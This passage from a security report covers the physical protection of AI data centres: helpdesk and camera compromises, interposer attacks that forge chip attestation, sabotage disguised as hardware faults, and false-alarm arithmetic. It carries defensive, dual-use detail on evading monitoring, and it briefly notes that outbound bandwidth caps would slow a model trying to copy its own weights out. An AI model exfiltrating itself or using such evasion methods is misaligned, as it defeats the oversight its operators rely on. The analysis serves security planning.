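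They then tried the stolen logins on customers' accounts to find out who managed each customer's operations and what equipment it kept there. They also checked whether the operator offered "remote hands", a service that lets customers have servers repaired without visiting. At most data centres, an on-site technician does this work. Someone who could place such an order in a customer's name might get a technician with a valid badge and repair order to work on the target machine, leaving nothing for the SIEM to flag.

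At the Singapore operator, the hackers took 1,210 customer records in 2021, apparently in a similar way. In January 2023 Resecurity found signs that someone had tried to access the customer accounts of ten organisations, some in India. Customers could use these accounts to order remote hands and get permission to enter the site or move equipment in or out. Resecurity also found stolen logins belonging to staff of an American data centre company that was a customer of one of the two operators.

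Both operators began making customers change their passwords around January 2023, some 16 months after the first warning. On 28 January the hackers offered the data for sale on a forum popular with ransomware gangs, and some of it appeared on another forum in February. Resecurity thinks the hackers may have wanted to sell the data before it lost its value, but it also thinks a state may have been posing as a criminal. It found no match between the hackers and any known group.

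Some customers told Resecurity that nobody had warned them of a breach. Resecurity's evidence about the cameras came from its contact with one of the hackers, and the operators didn't respond to those findings. Resecurity doesn't report that anyone watched the feeds, entered a building or touched a server. The case shows how much a support desk can reveal about a building. An operator can limit the damage by keeping camera and visitor systems separate from the helpdesk, and by phoning a known contact before accepting an unusual visit or repair order.

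### Cameras that help aim missiles

A hacked camera can also help someone attack from a distance. AWS's *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings* (November 2025) describes two cases in which hackers linked to Iran appear to have supported physical strikes, a practice Amazon calls cyber-enabled kinetic targeting.

In the first case, a group called Imperial Kitten, which Amazon suspects of working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, broke into a ship's Automatic Identification System, which reports its position, in December 2021. In August 2022 the group gained access to cameras aboard a ship. On 27 January 2024 it searched for the location of one particular ship, and on 1 February the US military reported that Yemen's Houthi forces had fired a missile at that ship, without effect.

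Amazon calls the connection unmistakable, but its published evidence is mainly the timing. Amazon doesn't explain how the information would have reached the Houthis. Ships also broadcast their positions openly, so whoever aimed the missile may not have needed hacked data.

In the second case, the camera and the target match more closely. MuddyWater, a group the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, set up a server on 13 May 2025 and used it on 17 June to reach another server carrying live camera pictures from Jerusalem. Iran fired missiles at the city on 23 June, and Israeli officials said the same day that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim. Amazon's security chief told CyberScoop that such pictures let planners correct the targeting while a weapon is still in flight.

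Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, later said that Iranian operatives had gained access to a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a missile hit the institute in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. His account comes from one side in the war.

The same tactic returned in 2026. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) records a surge in attempts to hack cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus from 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran. The attempts came from servers that Check Point, a security company, attributes to Iranian groups. They targeted Hikvision and Dahua cameras through five flaws for which fixes already existed.

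Check Point could see only networks that use its firewalls, as Bug.hr's *Od Irana do Ukrajine svi pokušavaju hakirati sigurnosne kamere* points out, so its data probably overstate Israel's share. It also counted attempts it blocked, which don't show how many cameras the hackers got into elsewhere. Jeong (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation for the Korean site iNews24, gives an official Israeli figure of about 250 important cameras breached this year. Check Point doesn't connect any camera to the drones that struck Amazon's sites in the Emirates on 1 March.

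Iran's opponents have done the same. Two anonymous sources told Kang and Mednick Israel had used hacked cameras, along with other intelligence, in the operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. One said hackers had had access to almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and had sent the information to servers in Israel.

A hacked camera would be more useful for checking damage after an attack, or for timing one to catch a shift change or a fuel delivery, than for finding a large AI site, which is visible in satellite images. Operators can keep their own cameras off the internet, update them and put them on a separate network. They have less control over a camera at the petrol station across the road, but they can ask its owner to secure or turn it. Israel's cyber agency made such a request after an intruder got into a camera above a farmer's chicken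 coop near the Lebanese border, and the farmer turned the camera so that it no longer showed military activity.

### Could a hacker wreck a site through its cooling?

Claroty warns in SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers* that a cooling failure can shut down servers, damage expensive hardware and cost millions of dollars. The flaws in Trane's controllers make a server shutdown plausible. An intruder who controls the cooling plant could probably stop it, and a dense rack without coolant overheats in well under a minute, as the earlier heating example shows.

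An intruder who controlled only the BMS would halt the work but would be less likely to damage the servers, because the chips' protection against overheating doesn't depend on the BMS. One who had also taken over the servers' management controllers might be able to weaken some of that protection, so operators should keep those controllers and the BMS on separate networks.

Coolant that is too cold is also a hazard. If it becomes much colder than the room air, water condenses on the pipes, and a chip's overheating protection doesn't guard against this. A minimum coolant temperature set locally in the cooling unit, which nobody can change remotely, would prevent it.

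Other equipment has protection of its own, though how much depends on how the builder installed it.

| System | Can work without the network | Usually depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Pressure relief valves, wired cut-outs on pumps and compressors, hand-operated valves | Temperature settings, alarms |
| Power | Breakers that trip by themselves, a manual bypass around the UPS | Remote switching of racks |
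| Doors | Mechanical locks, guards | Card lists, door logs |
| Cameras | Guard patrols | Live pictures, recordings |

Some modern breakers and cut-outs get their trip limits from software, so an intruder might be able to change those limits. An operator can test for this during maintenance by disconnecting the equipment from the network, checking that each cut-out still works, and then checking whether a remote command can change its limit.

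Heavy machinery may be easier to destroy than servers. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its electrical controls. Data centres use diesel generators for backup power, so the same kind of attack could affect them. The demonstrations by Trellix and Claroty showed control over individual products, not over a working data hall.

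Reports from real sites provide even less evidence. Claroty cites a claim from April 2026 that the Russian group Killnet had attacked a French data centre called STOR and the backup power supplier Alpha Technologies. The group said it had access to 120,000 uninterruptible power supplies on 6,000 networks. Claroty describes the theft of energy and monitoring data, but no loss of power, and it calls the control that the hackers displayed "alleged".

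The closest confirmed case is the October 2026 attack on the refrigeration of French supermarkets. Food keeps warming until someone notices, but chips shut themselves down when they overheat, so a similar attack on an AI site would most likely halt training suddenly. At a large site, the abrupt drop in power demand could also disturb the grid.

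## What can someone who touches the hardware or the cables do?

A hacker on the network can only send commands that some piece of equipment will accept. Someone who can open a server can also attach a device to its wiring, swap a part or carry the machine away, and the server's software may not detect any of this. Confidential computing is the main technical defence against the people who run a machine, but in 2025 researchers defeated it three times on server processors with devices costing $1,000 or less.

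### How a chip proves what it is running

In an ordinary server, whoever administers the operating system can read everything in memory, including a model's weights. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside part of memory for one customer's program, blocks other software from reading that part and encrypts the data on its way to the memory modules. The encryption keys stay inside the processor. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel has two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

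According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode encrypts its connection to the CPU and, in machines with several GPUs, the NVLink connections between them. Prompts, answers and weights cross these links.

Attestation lets a remote customer check the arrangement. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using an attestation key that only a genuine chip should hold. The GPU signs its own report. The developer checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. Once these checks succeed, and not before, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights and the GPU releases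 its session keys.

Anyone who extracts the attestation key can sign a false report on any computer, and the developer will see a valid signature. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on confidential computing with Anthropic, calls the technology promising as one part of a system for protecting weights.

The GPU's fast memory holds the weights unencrypted, even when other parts of the machine encrypt them. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the GPU reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. The GPU controls which programs can read this memory. That keeps out hostile software but not someone who can probe the memory directly. Probing it would take laboratory work, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the GPU. The CPU's main memory is easier to reach, because it usually comes in modules that a technician can unplug by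 hand.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

All three attacks of 2025 used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. In two attacks, the device only recorded encrypted traffic. In Battering RAM, it redirected some addresses, which let the attacker corrupt protected memory or replace its contents with older data, according to The Hacker News (2025). Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the two earlier devices, used in WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

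| Attack | Memory type | What the device did | Reported cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven, Birmingham) | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses | $50 | Secrecy and integrity of memory under Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted traffic | Up to $1,000 | Secrecy under Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue) | DDR5, the newer type | Recorded encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | Secrecy under Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP; trust in attestation for Intel and, indirectly, NVIDIA |

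Recording encrypted data is useful because server processors encrypt a value the same way each time it is written to the same address. An observer without the key can therefore see when a value repeats and, if there are few possible values, may be able to work out which one it is. An older version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel stopped varying the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

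Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used it to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. They ran AI workloads unprotected and still passed NVIDIA's check, without breaking its chip, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest processors they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature that AMD had added to hide encrypted data from other software.

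For a developer, the forged report is probably the more serious result. The attacker need not enter the developer's data centre, because one genuine server in a garage can supply the key. A developer that relied on attestation alone might then send its weights to the attacker. The researchers showed this kind of failure with a notebook program and a chatbot interface, and did not steal a large model's weights.

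The attacks also require control of the machine's system software as well as physical access, which rules out most cleaners and guards but not the company that runs the servers. An operator can reduce the risk from its own staff by not letting the same people open machines and administer them. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time for a TEE.fail attack at 15 minutes with the equipment ready, which is less than the 20 minutes that the server's case was open in the example of the technician's visit.

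### What the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both responded that the attacks fell outside what their products promise. On WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 paper, which said that this type of memory encryption gives only limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. Its notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) took the same position on the newer processors.

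AMD planned no fix in response to either researchers who included the Battering RAM team (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. The same exclusion applies to NVIDIA's chips. Thiergart and colleagues, discussing Blackwell, note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

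These replies are consistent with the companies' published terms, and the companies could have patched little. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the memory encryption built into existing processors. Intel did recommend an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But an integrity check detects altered data, so it would probably do little against a device that only reads data.

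AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD issued updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution, although it was also outside the threat model.

The exclusion matters a good deal to a developer in a rented hall. The developer may buy confidential computing because it does not fully trust the landlord, who has the keys to the building. The chips still protect the developer from the landlord's administrators and software, but protection against someone with an interposer comes from doors, guards and contracts.

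### Proving where a machine is

Attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is, so several groups have tried to add a way to verify location. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a set of servers sign a certificate for each one. The certificate contains the processor's unique identifier, which also appears in the processor's own attestation, so a customer can compare the two. If an attacker tries to pass off a machine in a garage as one in a bank's data centre, the identifiers won't match.

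The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available. An owner who sells a server or discovers tampering can cancel its certificate immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposes a standard format for the signed statement that a given machine belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further and keeps a shared register of processors and their physical locations. Its members may witness a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry. Sakurai considers this costly, but it means that a customer need not rely on the owner's word.

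All of these schemes require the customer to trust whoever guards the chip rather than the chip itself. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation to protect those machines. The schemes therefore help a developer who rents from a well-guarded cloud provider much more than one who fears its own technicians. An insider who extracted the key from one certified server could forge reports in that server's name until the owner noticed and cancelled the certificate.

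Newer hardware encrypts more of the connections. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing at up to 98% of normal speed, so lost speed is becoming a weaker reason to leave it off. Someone who tapped a link inside such a rack would record only encrypted data. However, the memory traffic in the 2025 attacks was also encrypted, so a buyer should ask whether the link encrypts identical data differently each time.

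### Altered parts, stolen chips and stray signals

Anyone who takes out the memory module can see an interposer, but a change inside a chip is much harder to find. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture could add a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. In their SL5 draft, they ask chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques from design to assembly, and developers to inspect critical parts before first use and at intervals afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

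Under the draft, developers should also test a sample of new accelerators to check that each chip blocks the host computer from its memory, gives valid proof of its identity and rejects firmware without the right signature. Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects a whole batch, but it is likely to miss a single altered chip. If a saboteur has changed one accelerator in a delivery of 1,000 and the developer tests 50, the chance of picking it is 5%. A test on arrival can also miss a device that behaves normally at first, such as the Battering RAM interposer, which turned malicious only when its makers flipped a switch. This is one reason for the repeated inspections.

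Stealing a chip deprives its owner of the hardware and the work it would have done, but it rarely gives the thief a model. Accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and weights on stolen drives are useless to the thief if the developer encrypted them and kept the key elsewhere. However, the thief has time to examine the chip using laboratory methods that nobody could use unnoticed in a data hall. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes such methods, including cutting into a chip with an ion beam. The thief would look for the identity key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, since it might allow the stolen chip, or an imitation of it, to pass as one of the developer's own.

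The remedy is to cancel a missing accelerator's identity, as one would cancel a missing access card, so that other machines won't exchange data with it, and to check every spare and returned part by serial number. A chip that disappears for a week and comes back is as suspect as one from an unknown supplier.

Other attacks don't require opening the chip. A chip's power consumption and timing vary with the data it processes, so an attacker who measures them can sometimes infer a secret. A laser or an electromagnetic pulse can also make a chip fail at a chosen moment, such as during a security check. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* reports that researchers have tried physical attacks on systems running language models, mostly on ordinary chips. It treats attacks on the multi-part chips in large AI servers as equally realistic.

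Eavesdroppers can also work at a distance. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a television set with modest additions could reproduce the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. An AI hall is a harder target than one screen, because thousands of chips emit signals at once and the model weights are enormous. But stealing the right encryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long, could unlock the weights.

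The main defence is the shielding and conditioned power that the SL5 draft requires. The draft also bans cameras and microphones from its secure areas, called Red Zones.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips and cables

In most servers, the host computer controls the accelerators, so an intruder who takes over the host is close to getting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that restrict the host's access themselves. The chip would block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. It would run only code with an approved signature and check the identity of other accelerators without going through the host. All data moving between chips would be encrypted.

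Current chips fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's own trusted execution environment, which TEE.fail defeated. The draft points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the processor. It also warns that a compromised host might run approved operations in an order that leaks data. Possible fixes are to approve only whole sequences or to combine the operations into a few larger programs that developers can check in advance.

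A chip must hold some of the data in readable form to compute on the weights, so the draft calls for tamper protection wherever that happens. Each developer can choose the mechanism. For example, sensors might detect that someone has opened the package, and the chip might then erase its secrets. Such features take years to develop, so a developer has to press its suppliers for them while they are still designing the chip.

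A chip cannot protect data once it is in a fibre. Someone with access to a cable can divert a little of the light and copy the traffic without interrupting it, so a tap is harder to notice than a cut. An operator who measures the light may detect the small loss. Encryption is the main protection, but an eavesdropper can store the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if someone finds a weakness in the encryption.

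The draft therefore asks for both encryption and a guarded route. Traffic from Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models, would travel in hardened, alarmed conduit whenever it left the Red Zone. Ordinary rules for the US government's secure rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft also requires it for encrypted traffic between buildings. The alarm is useful only if guards can reach the cable before the intruder has finished, so this protection suits a campus better than a route hundreds of kilometres long.

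The draft requires paired encryption devices on links between sites. The devices would work in series, so that the second encrypts what the first has already encrypted. Using different suppliers keeps one flaw in a shared design from defeating both. Each device must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption equipment. Governments and their contractors can buy devices that meet a stricter National Security Agency standard.

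### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Encryption doesn't help if the thief is already inside and sends the weights out through a permitted connection. The draft's physical cap on outgoing data would slow this theft, because hardware at the edge of the Weight Enclave limits the rate even if the thief controls every computer inside. The cap would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out.

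Copying out a 1-terabyte file of weights at 1 megabyte per second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A thief may be able to shorten this by compressing the weights first, with some loss of quality.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if the thief shrinks it to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 6.9 hours |
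| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |

These times are the best case for the thief, because they assume that nothing else uses the connection. If legitimate traffic takes up 80% of a 1-megabyte cap and the thief wants to avoid disturbing it, copying the full file takes about 58 days. But if the thief has access to two enclaves that hold the same weights, the time halves. The cap only delays the theft, so somebody still has to notice that the line has been unusually busy for a week.

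Whether a developer can work under a low bandwidth cap depends on what the model does. Models produce text in tokens, fragments of words that average roughly four bytes in English, so one megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens per second. That is a lot of text for a research team, but a public service that sends 50 tokens per second to each of a million people at once needs about 200 megabytes per second. At that rate, the terabyte of weights could leave in under an hour and a half. Thiergart and colleagues say their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs, and that a developer needs other controls where they aren't. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or sending only summaries of results.

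The cap does little to protect research secrets, since a description of a new training method might fit in a file that can be sent in a second. It also makes training across several sites difficult. At 1 megabyte per second, a day's traffic comes to about 86 gigabytes, and the draft forbids any direct network connection between Weight Enclaves. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, an idea that Thiergart and colleagues themselves call speculative. The drives would need guarding in transit.

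### A data centre designed around fewer functions

Another way to protect the hardware is to limit what the site does. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run models already trained elsewhere. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, one-way gateways like the one in NIST's power plant installation. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications.

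The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) describe a closely related exercise. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the losses the owner wants to avoid, then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. The result had fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted deliveries and very few people on site, and its users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

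These restrictions limit the attacks described in this section. Restricting entry means fewer people can fit an interposer, and keeping deliveries rare lets staff inspect each one properly. Keeping the software unchanged gives an intruder less chance to install a program that sends out the weights.

RAND says that the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence analyst who submits documents in the evening and reads the results in the morning might not mind the delay, but an ordinary chatbot user would. Developers could not experiment on the model inside, and installing a newer one would presumably require opening the site to a carefully checked delivery.

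Repairs would be awkward too, because hardware in large AI sites fails daily and few people would be there to fix it. These failures disrupt training more than they disrupt running a finished model. When a finished model is running, a failed server usually stops only one copy of it, so the builder can install spares and leave broken machines until the next scheduled visit.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time, but it now says that secure inference sites can be built with proven technologies. The two judgements are compatible because the newer one covers a much narrower task. The newer judgement is also based on a design, not a working site, and RAND advises those interested to start detailed design and build prototypes.

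## Why do incidents that cross the physical–digital boundary go unnoticed?

At most AI sites, technicians, contractors and spare parts arrive every day, so a planted device or a sabotaged pump can look routine. An operator may miss an incident that crosses the physical–digital boundary even with a record of every step. An unexpected person or fault would stand out at the secure inference site that RAND proposes, because it would have few visitors and few repairs.

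### Records in different hands

Guards, facilities staff and the SOC usually keep separate logs, so none of them may see the whole incident. ASIS International's *The Benefit of Converging Physical Security Data with Insider Threat Programs* reports that most insider-threat programmes rely on digital behaviour, such as network access, data transfers and printing. It argues that this evidence arrives late, because people usually decide to act against an employer weeks or months before their computer use looks odd. ASIS represents the managers who look after door records, so it has an interest in promoting their use, but network logs do contain little information about who visited a rack.

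In July 2025 the security company Group-IB described a case in which the useful evidence was all digital. A criminal group known as UNC2891 had attached a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. The device had a 4G modem, so the group could control it over the mobile phone network, bypassing the bank's perimeter firewall.

The investigation began when Group-IB noticed unusual activity on the bank's internal monitoring server, according to TechSpot's *Hackers use hidden Raspberry Pi and custom malware to attack bank ATMs*. The server was sending a signal every 600 seconds and repeatedly trying to connect to the Raspberry Pi. The investigators' standard tools listed the programs running on the server, but none matched these connections. The investigators wondered whether the tools were missing idle programs, so they wrote a script that recorded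 the server's connections every second for ten minutes. The script recorded the same connections, but the investigators still found no matching program.

The investigators then copied the server's memory and found two hostile programs in it. The attackers had named them after ordinary Linux login software but were running them from unusual folders. They had hidden both with a Linux feature that lets one folder cover another, so tools that looked up the programs' details found nothing suspicious. Public reports on hacking had not described this trick before.

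The monitoring server was a good place to hide because it could reach almost every server in the bank's data centre. Group-IB says the attackers wanted to reach the server that handles cash machine transactions and forge approvals for withdrawals, but did not get that far. They also had access to the mail server, which had its own internet connection, and kept that access after the Raspberry Pi was gone. An operator who finds an unknown device therefore has to unplug it and search the machines it could reach.

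The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody knew how the group had gained physical access. American Banker adds that Group-IB did not describe the exact location, which could have been a single cash machine or a more central part of the network. A door record or camera footage might have identified whoever fitted the device. Without such evidence, the bank could fix the weakness in its network but not the one in its building. The same group carried out three attacks on two Indonesian banks between February 2022 and July 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation*.

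### Equipment that records little or nothing

Some controllers keep no log. NIST's guide to operational technology warns that some systems lack error logging, and OVH had no records from the UPS where its Strasbourg fire may have started. Door systems do keep logs, but these can omit many visits.

In the doctoral dissertation *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models*, Cheh (2019) examined the door records of a railway station with 62 staff rooms. Some doors had no card reader. People could leave most rooms without a card, so the log showed that a door had opened from the inside but not who had left or how many people. A few valid entries had no name attached, and in one case people entered after the reader had refused a card.

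Visitors to the station's server room also had to sign a paper book. Cheh grouped the book's entries into 80 visits and found that 36 of them had no matching entry in the card log, while about 60% of the card log's entries had no matching visit in the book. Anyone relying on only one of these records would have missed a large share of the visits.

Many of the people missing from a door's records had followed a colleague through it. Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating*, counted 3,999 such cases at the station in 17 months. They used the building's layout to find them. If someone taps a card at an outer door and then at an inner one, and the only route between them passes a third reader, that person must have gone through the third door without tapping. According to the dissertation, 201 of the 781 people in the log did this at least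 once. Much of this tailgating was harmless, because staff have to escort visitors who have no card.

An alarm for doors that stay open too long can catch tailgating, but most of its alerts may be false. To test the idea, Cheh watched five of the station's doors for eight hours in total and compared what happened with the log. The log showed 12 cases of a door staying open for more than ten seconds, and only three were tailgating.

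### Clocks that reverse cause and effect

Clock errors widen the period an analyst has to search and can also reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a cooling unit fails at 14:00 and a technician arrives at 14:08 to repair it. If the unit's clock is ten minutes fast, it records the fault at 14:10, and the technician seems to have caused it. If instead a saboteur enters at 14:08 and breaks the unit at 14:10, a clock that is ten minutes slow records the fault at 14:00, and the saboteur seems to have come to fix it.

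Cheh compared the station's card log with its equipment logs, but the railway collected them separately, so Cheh had to assume that their clocks agreed. The times in the paper books were rough, and some were missing. An innocent technician is likely to be asked for an explanation and can point to the repair order, but a saboteur may never be questioned if timing errors make the visit appear to follow the fault.

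### People who are allowed to be there

An insider's card opens the door because the insider is authorised to enter. *Physical Access Log Analysis*, by Poh, Lee and colleagues, describes a technician at Singapore's Changi Airport who misused a pass to enter the transit area almost 50 times to buy duty-free goods. The door system accepted the pass each time because it could check the pass but not the purpose of the visit.

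Insiders can also have someone else use their card. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports a 2024 indictment in which prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer had uploaded more than 500 confidential files, some about the data centres where Google trains its AI models. Google questioned him in December 2023, and prosecutors said that he had a colleague scan his badge at the building three times that week so that he would seem to be at work. A rule that compares badge scans with login locations could expose this, but only if the absent person logs in from somewhere else.

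On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco buildings. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. It was the size of a thumb, had a microphone and could connect to a camera, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. It had probably been there since about 28 September, and investigators could not read its encrypted data. The case is still before the courts.

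OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and that this pointed to one of its engineers. It fired the engineer and told the FBI, which made an arrest on 9 October. The engineer is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The engineer first appeared in court on 13 October and later pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

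The OpenAI conference room had no camera when the listening device was placed there. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the offices showed the arrested engineer near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. The engineer was not authorised to enter it, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). On 5 October, after the first device had been discovered, a bag containing the engineer's wallet, identification and a similar recorder was found in the building.

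The criminal complaint also alleges that the engineer planned to place more devices and had asked about building addresses and meeting rooms, including the rooms' capacities and calendars. It does not say what the recordings were for. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

Most of the alleged behaviour would look normal in an employee. People walk past conference rooms and ask when they are free, and the camera footage became significant only after the device was found. A recorder that stores sound without transmitting it also produces no traffic for the SOC to detect. Regular searches of the rooms are the surest way to find one, and RAND's scale includes routine sweeps for hidden devices from SL3 upwards.

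### Broken hardware as cover

Sabotage can resemble an ordinary fault, and large training runs have many of those. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, almost eight a day, while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Sites have since grown much larger. If each GPU caused interruptions at the same rate, a run on 100,000 of them would stop about 47 times a day. This extrapolation is uncertain because newer chips may be more or less reliable and newer software can work around some failures, but it is roughly in line with Guo and Tomlinson's 2026 account of failures every day and sometimes every hour. Nobody can investigate every failure as a possible crime, so staff restart the job and replace the part.

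Silent data corruption, where the chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, is rarer than reported faults and harder to investigate. Meta attributed six of 419 interruptions over 54 days to it. If such faults occur at random at that rate, nine or more would occur in about 15% of 54-day periods. A saboteur who added three to the usual six would therefore leave a total that could plausibly be due to chance. The count also leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

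The location of faults may be more useful than their number for detecting sabotage. Worn or defective chips should fail all over the site, while a saboteur can only damage machines within reach. An operator could check whether racks fail more often in the weeks after a particular person has worked on them. But technicians visit racks that are already failing, so this check would make an honest specialist in difficult repairs look worse than a careful saboteur who did routine work. A fairer test would compare people who did the same kind of job on machines with similar histories.

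An intruder can also use a fault as an excuse to enter a room. In part of the railway study, Cheh stopped flagging people who entered a room after a device there had failed. For some staff, this cut the share of innocent entries that raised an alarm by an average of 45 percentage points across four rooms. The rule is sensible, but anyone who can make a device fail, perhaps remotely through the BMS, can use it to enter without being flagged.

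### Why nearly every alarm is false

An operator could solve all these problems with its records and still have trouble finding an intruder, because real incidents are rare. Suppose the SIEM makes 10,000 checks a day, such as comparing a door opening with the logins that follow. Each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, the system detects 99% of real incidents, and there is one real incident a year.

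False alarms a year = 10,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 3,650

True alarms a year = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

Chance that an alert is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3,650) ≈ 0.03%

The system correctly dismisses 99.9% of innocent events, yet it raises about 3,700 false alerts for every real one. An analyst would deal with ten false alarms a day but only about one real alert a year. After a few months, even a conscientious analyst is likely to start closing alerts without checking them properly. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.7 million checks.

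A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the SIEM alerts an analyst only when another sensor also reports something odd, and that this sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time and detects 90% of real incidents. False alarms then fall from 3,650 to 36.5 a year. Only about 2.4% of alerts are real, but the analyst gets just one every ten days and can send a guard each time. However, the chance of missing the incident rises from 1% to 11%, because both signals must now detect it (0.99 × 0.9 = 89%).

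The calculation assumes that the two signals produce false alarms independently. In a data centre, that is often untrue because one maintenance visit can trip both. A technician who replaces a power unit, for example, opens the door, takes the rack offline, changes its electrical load and connects a device with a new address.

Suppose maintenance visits cause half of the 3,650 false alarms, and 80% of those visits also set off the second signal. The visits then produce 1,825 × 0.8 = 1,460 false alerts a year, and the other half of the false alarms adds about 18. The chance that an alert is real drops to 0.06%, only about twice what it was with one signal.

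| What the SIEM requires | False alerts a year | Chance of catching the incident | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 3,650 | 99% | 0.03% |
| Two independent signals | 37 | 89% | 2.4% |
| Two signals that maintenance often trips together | 1,478 | 89% | 0.06% |
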